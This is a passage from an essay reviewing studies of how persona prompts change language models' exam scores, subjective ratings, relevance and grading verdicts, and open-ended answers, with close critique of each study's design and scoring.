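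Each persona had only one wording, so the results apply to those wordings. The standard system prompt described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", which may have reduced the effect of adding an expert persona.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found more benefit from expert personas, but only when a second model wrote a narrow persona to fit each question. These personas significantly raised accuracy across nine models, while fixed ones such as "an expert in math" did not. The tailored personas may have worked as hints. One example that guided the second model pairs a problem about colliding carts with "an expert in elastic collisions", which names the topic the solver needs. In another, the model must follow a passage that conflicts with its training, and the expert applies the text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for the task.

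The same study judged robustness to irrelevant details by the worst of 12 names (such as "Your name is Gustavo") or the worst of six favourite colours. The worst persona differed significantly from the no-persona baseline on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. But if these personas had no effect and every prompt were equally noisy, the worst of 12 names would fall significantly below the baseline on about 16% of tasks, and the worst of six colours on about 10%. Chance could explain the low end of the range but not the high end. A regression that used all the irrelevant personas also showed significant drops.

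In the regressions, each step towards a narrower specialism added 0.8 percentage points, and each step up in education added 0.7. Gains of that size are hard to attribute to expertise if a favourite colour can change the score by more. The models answered each question once, at temperature zero, so the study averages over many questions but not over repeated runs or different wordings.

### Why an expert might score worse

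Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, introduced PRISM, a method that applies expert personas only where they help. Their experiments with ordinary persona prompts found losses on MMLU in all five models for which they published full results:

| MMLU accuracy | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Matched expert |
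|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | no default to remove | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The twelve personas included a writer, a critic and a safety monitor. On average they lowered the scores about as much as the matched experts did, so expertise doesn't explain most of the loss. Length doesn't explain much of it either. In one comparison, a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a description of about 150 tokens lowered it to 66.3%.

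Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. Part of Llama's loss may have a simpler cause. In the table, removing Llama's default system prompt lowered its score by 4.4 points even without a persona, and a persona placed in the system prompt may also replace that default.

Scoring may account for more. The researchers took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, a method that Hua and colleagues found to be very sensitive to the prompt template. One result looks very much like a scoring problem. The "expert" persona for both social science and miscellaneous subjects was a "genuinely helpful assistant". With it, Llama fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science, which is no better than guessing, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% on miscellaneous subjects. A loss of knowledge is unlikely to affect the two so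 differently under the same persona. Reading the model's written answers would help show whether scoring caused the drop.

### Subjective ratings

A rating of how offensive a comment is has no correct answer, which leaves a persona more room to change it. To find out how much it should change, we need to know how far human ratings depend on the rater. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, took ten sets of human ratings of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony, and fitted

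rating ~ persona variables + (1 | text)

The persona variables described the rater. They were mainly demographic, such as age and gender, but some datasets also included attitudes and habits. These variables explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance, and only one dataset reached 10%. For comparison, such variables explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

Persona variables explain small shares of the variance partly because the texts differ so much. In one toxicity dataset, persona variables explained 4.5% of the variance and the texts explained 56.6%. Among people who rated the same text, the persona variables therefore explained about 10% of the variation (4.5 of 43.4 points).

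These figures limit how much a faithful persona should change. If persona variables explain a share s of the variance, then

standard deviation of the persona effects = √s × standard deviation of the ratings

If s = 5% and ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the persona effects have a standard deviation of 0.27 points. A model whose personas typically moved ratings by a full point would exaggerate the differences between people, as models did on European survey questions. The 0.27-point limit is approximate, because the regression ignored interactions and most datasets recorded little about the raters. A detailed biography could justify larger effects.

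Hu and Collier then asked six models to predict individual ratings with and without the rater's details, using 600 ratings from each of four datasets. The details helped only modestly. On one toxicity dataset, they reduced the average error by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, but the predictions explained one percentage point less of the variance in ratings. Moving all the predicted ratings closer to the human average would reduce the error without better predicting which people rate a text higher. Hu and Collier collected one prediction per prompt, and on that dataset they also tried reordered and paraphrased persona descriptions.

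The paper's best-known figure, 81%, is easy to misread. It is a ratio:

variance explained by a 70-billion-parameter model with persona prompts / variance explained by a regression trained on people's real answers

81% of the variance explained by the regression is 58% of the total variance if the regression explains 72%, but only 4% if it explains 5%. The 81% figure comes from survey questions, and the answers to some of them depend strongly on who is answering. The paper's introduction leaves out the regression and describes the figure as 81% of the variance "found in human responses", which would be a much larger claim.

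da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, measured the effect of personas on ratings of city photographs. They built 24 personas from gender, income, politics and personality, and had Qwen3-VL-8B rate 50 photographs 50 times as each persona, from −2 (negative) to +2 (positive). On average, 87% of a persona's ratings of a photograph matched its most common rating. That stability says little about personas, because the temperature was 0.1 and the random seed was fixed.

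The personas differed little from one another. Low-income personas gave an average rating of −0.32, and high-income personas −0.04. Conservative and progressive personas differed by 0.10 points, and male and female personas did not differ measurably. Persona explained 0.8% of the variation in ratings. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁹, but the test treated nearly 60,000 ratings of 50 photographs as independent.

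These averages could hide persona effects that raised the ratings of some photographs and lowered those of others. The personas were also bare labels in a single template, such as "Economic status: Low income", so a fuller description might have had more effect.

The model's ratings agreed with the most common human rating at least as well without a persona as with one. The model chose one of the two extreme ratings about 66% of the time without a persona and 78% with one, while people did so 35% of the time. But the prompt without a persona called the model "an impartial image annotator" and told it to be objective, which could have made its ratings more neutral. The most common human rating is also a poor standard for judging personas, because a faithful portrayal of someone with unusual views would disagree with it.

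### Verdicts on other systems' work

When a model grades other systems, a persona can affect which system ranks first. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this on search systems in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. Six models judged how relevant documents were to 140 search queries, using a standard prompt and five assessor roles. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the personas included a single parent who campaigns for education reform and a designer of nightclub interiors.

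The personas made some judgments stricter or more lenient but seldom reversed them. The ranking of search systems stayed much the same with larger models but was less stable with smaller ones. A uniform change in strictness doesn't change the ranking, but giving lower scores to the kind of document that one system tends to return can. Rank changes occurred mainly in certain types of system, such as those that use neural networks to rank documents.

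For three of the roles, the descriptions came from two collections, one with short sketches of people and the other with lists of professional skills. The choice of collection mattered less than the role or the model. This suggests that the results don't depend on one style of description, although it isn't a strict paraphrase control because the two collections describe different people. The temperature was zero, which reduces run-to-run noise but may not remove it, as Ayyagari found with other judges.

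*SLMJury* gave its judges an easier task. They saw a question, the correct answer and a student's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. The lenient persona that had little effect on Qwen3-14B lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score from 86.8% to 76.6% over 64,824 verdicts. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored roughly 70%.

The lenient persona is "a supportive teacher grading student work". The prompt then tells the judge to give partial credit and to look for the core idea, while the task prompt says to consider only the final answer. LLaMA may therefore have lost accuracy because it followed one instruction over another, and the teacher may have had nothing to do with it. Separating the role from the rule requires four prompts:

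| | No extra grading rule | "Give partial credit" |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Baseline | Rule alone |
| Supportive teacher | Role alone | Lenient persona |

*SLMJury* tested only the baseline and the full lenient persona, so it measured the combined effect of the role and the rule. It also used only one wording for each persona.

The personas' meanings don't easily explain other results from the study. Qwen3-4B became more accurate with all six personas when it gave quick verdicts, including the strict one (up 1.5 points) and the lenient one (up 2.2). Sensitivity also depended on how long the judge could reason. When long answers were allowed, LLaMA's loss under the lenient persona shrank to 2.4 points, while Phi-4-mini's loss under the strict persona grew from 1.4 to 11.9.

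### Open-ended tasks

An open-ended answer can change in many ways at once, so the result depends on what the researcher scores. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* used requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role, such as "as a data scientist". Eight models handled each request with and without the role, in conversations of three to five turns with a simulated user.

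Expert depth rose by 8 to 20 percentage points in six models and hardly changed in Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compliance with explicit constraints, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences", fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight. A program checked the constraints, so a judge model's preferences can't explain the fall. Adjusting for answer length hardly changed the size of the fall.

The other scores came mainly from Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the eight models and played the simulated user. When Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescored 200 pairs, the gains in expert depth and procedural completeness remained. The effects on factual correctness and on consistency between turns were positive or negative depending on the judge, so the study doesn't show whether personas help or harm either one.

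Persona answers also tended to contain more unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics. That difference disappeared after adjusting for length, which suggests that personas led to more of these claims by making answers longer. Users would still receive the extra unsupported claims.

The roles came from many users, so the average effect doesn't depend on one persona or sentence. The average is better evidence about real requests than a test of a few invented experts. But the study compared one conversation with another, and each model's earlier answers affected the later turns, so a striking difference on a single request may be noise.

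Hu and colleagues also tested open-ended answers and concluded that expert personas help with tasks such as writing and role-play but harm maths and coding. The evidence is weak, since each category had only ten questions. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell by 0.65 on a ten-point scale, but the two scores had margins of error of about 0.6 and 1.0. With Mistral-7B, the matched expert personas lowered scores in all eight categories, including writing and role-play.

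The clearest gain was in refusals of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. A long description of a safety monitor raised refusals from 42 to 56 of 79 prompts. The description told the model to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so part of the gain may come from the model following that instruction. The short label "You are a safety monitor" stated no rule and added seven refusals, half as many as the long description.

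### A pattern with several possible causes

The designs limit how far these results can be combined:

| Study | Repeats | Versions of each persona | What the design can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil and colleagues | 25 runs | One | Effects of these exact prompts on exam scores |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | One answer, temperature zero | One | Irrelevant details can change scores |
| Hu and colleagues | MMLU answers read from probabilities | Three lengths | Scores change when a persona is present, but not why |
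| Hu and Collier | One prediction | Paraphrases on one dataset | How much a rater's details improve predictions |
| da Silva and colleagues | 50 runs | One | Average differences between personas in one model |
| Mohtadi and colleagues | Temperature zero | Two sources for three roles | Sensitivity of labels and rankings to the assessor's role |
| *SLMJury* | One verdict per answer | One | Joint effect of a role and its grading rules |
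| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | One conversation | Many users' own wordings | Average effect of roles that users request |

Personas tended to change judgments most when their text implied how to answer. Examples include "lenient", "safety monitor", the rules for the clinical chairs, and the traditionalist's firm views in the moral questionnaire. By contrast, "Gender: Male" implies almost nothing about how to judge a photograph of a street, and "a world-class expert in Physics" adds no information about physics to the prompt.

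The amount of freedom a task allows is a weaker predictor of how much personas change judgments. Open-ended answers changed a great deal, but ratings of photographs hardly changed, even though they also had room to. The judges in *SLMJury* were given the correct answer, and one still lost 10 points.

Adding a persona can also change a model's answers regardless of what the persona describes. Personas with favourite colours lowered exam scores, and personas with opposite grading styles both made Qwen3-4B more accurate. The cause could be the extra text, the loss of a default system prompt or the scoring method. A control text of the same length, in the same place in the prompt, would help to separate these explanations.

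Larger models were steadier as judges, but they aren't steadier on every task. Llama-3.1-70B was among the models most affected by favourite colours, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on robustness to irrelevant details.

Most of these studies cover one kind of judgment, and they use different models, personas and scoring. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between exam questions and open-ended tasks comes from the kind of judgment itself. A direct test would have one model rate the 50 proposals, answer factual questions about them and write a recommendation on each, using the same ten wordings of the nurse and the economist for all three tasks. If the personas changed the ratings but not the factual answers, differences in persona wording could not be the reason.
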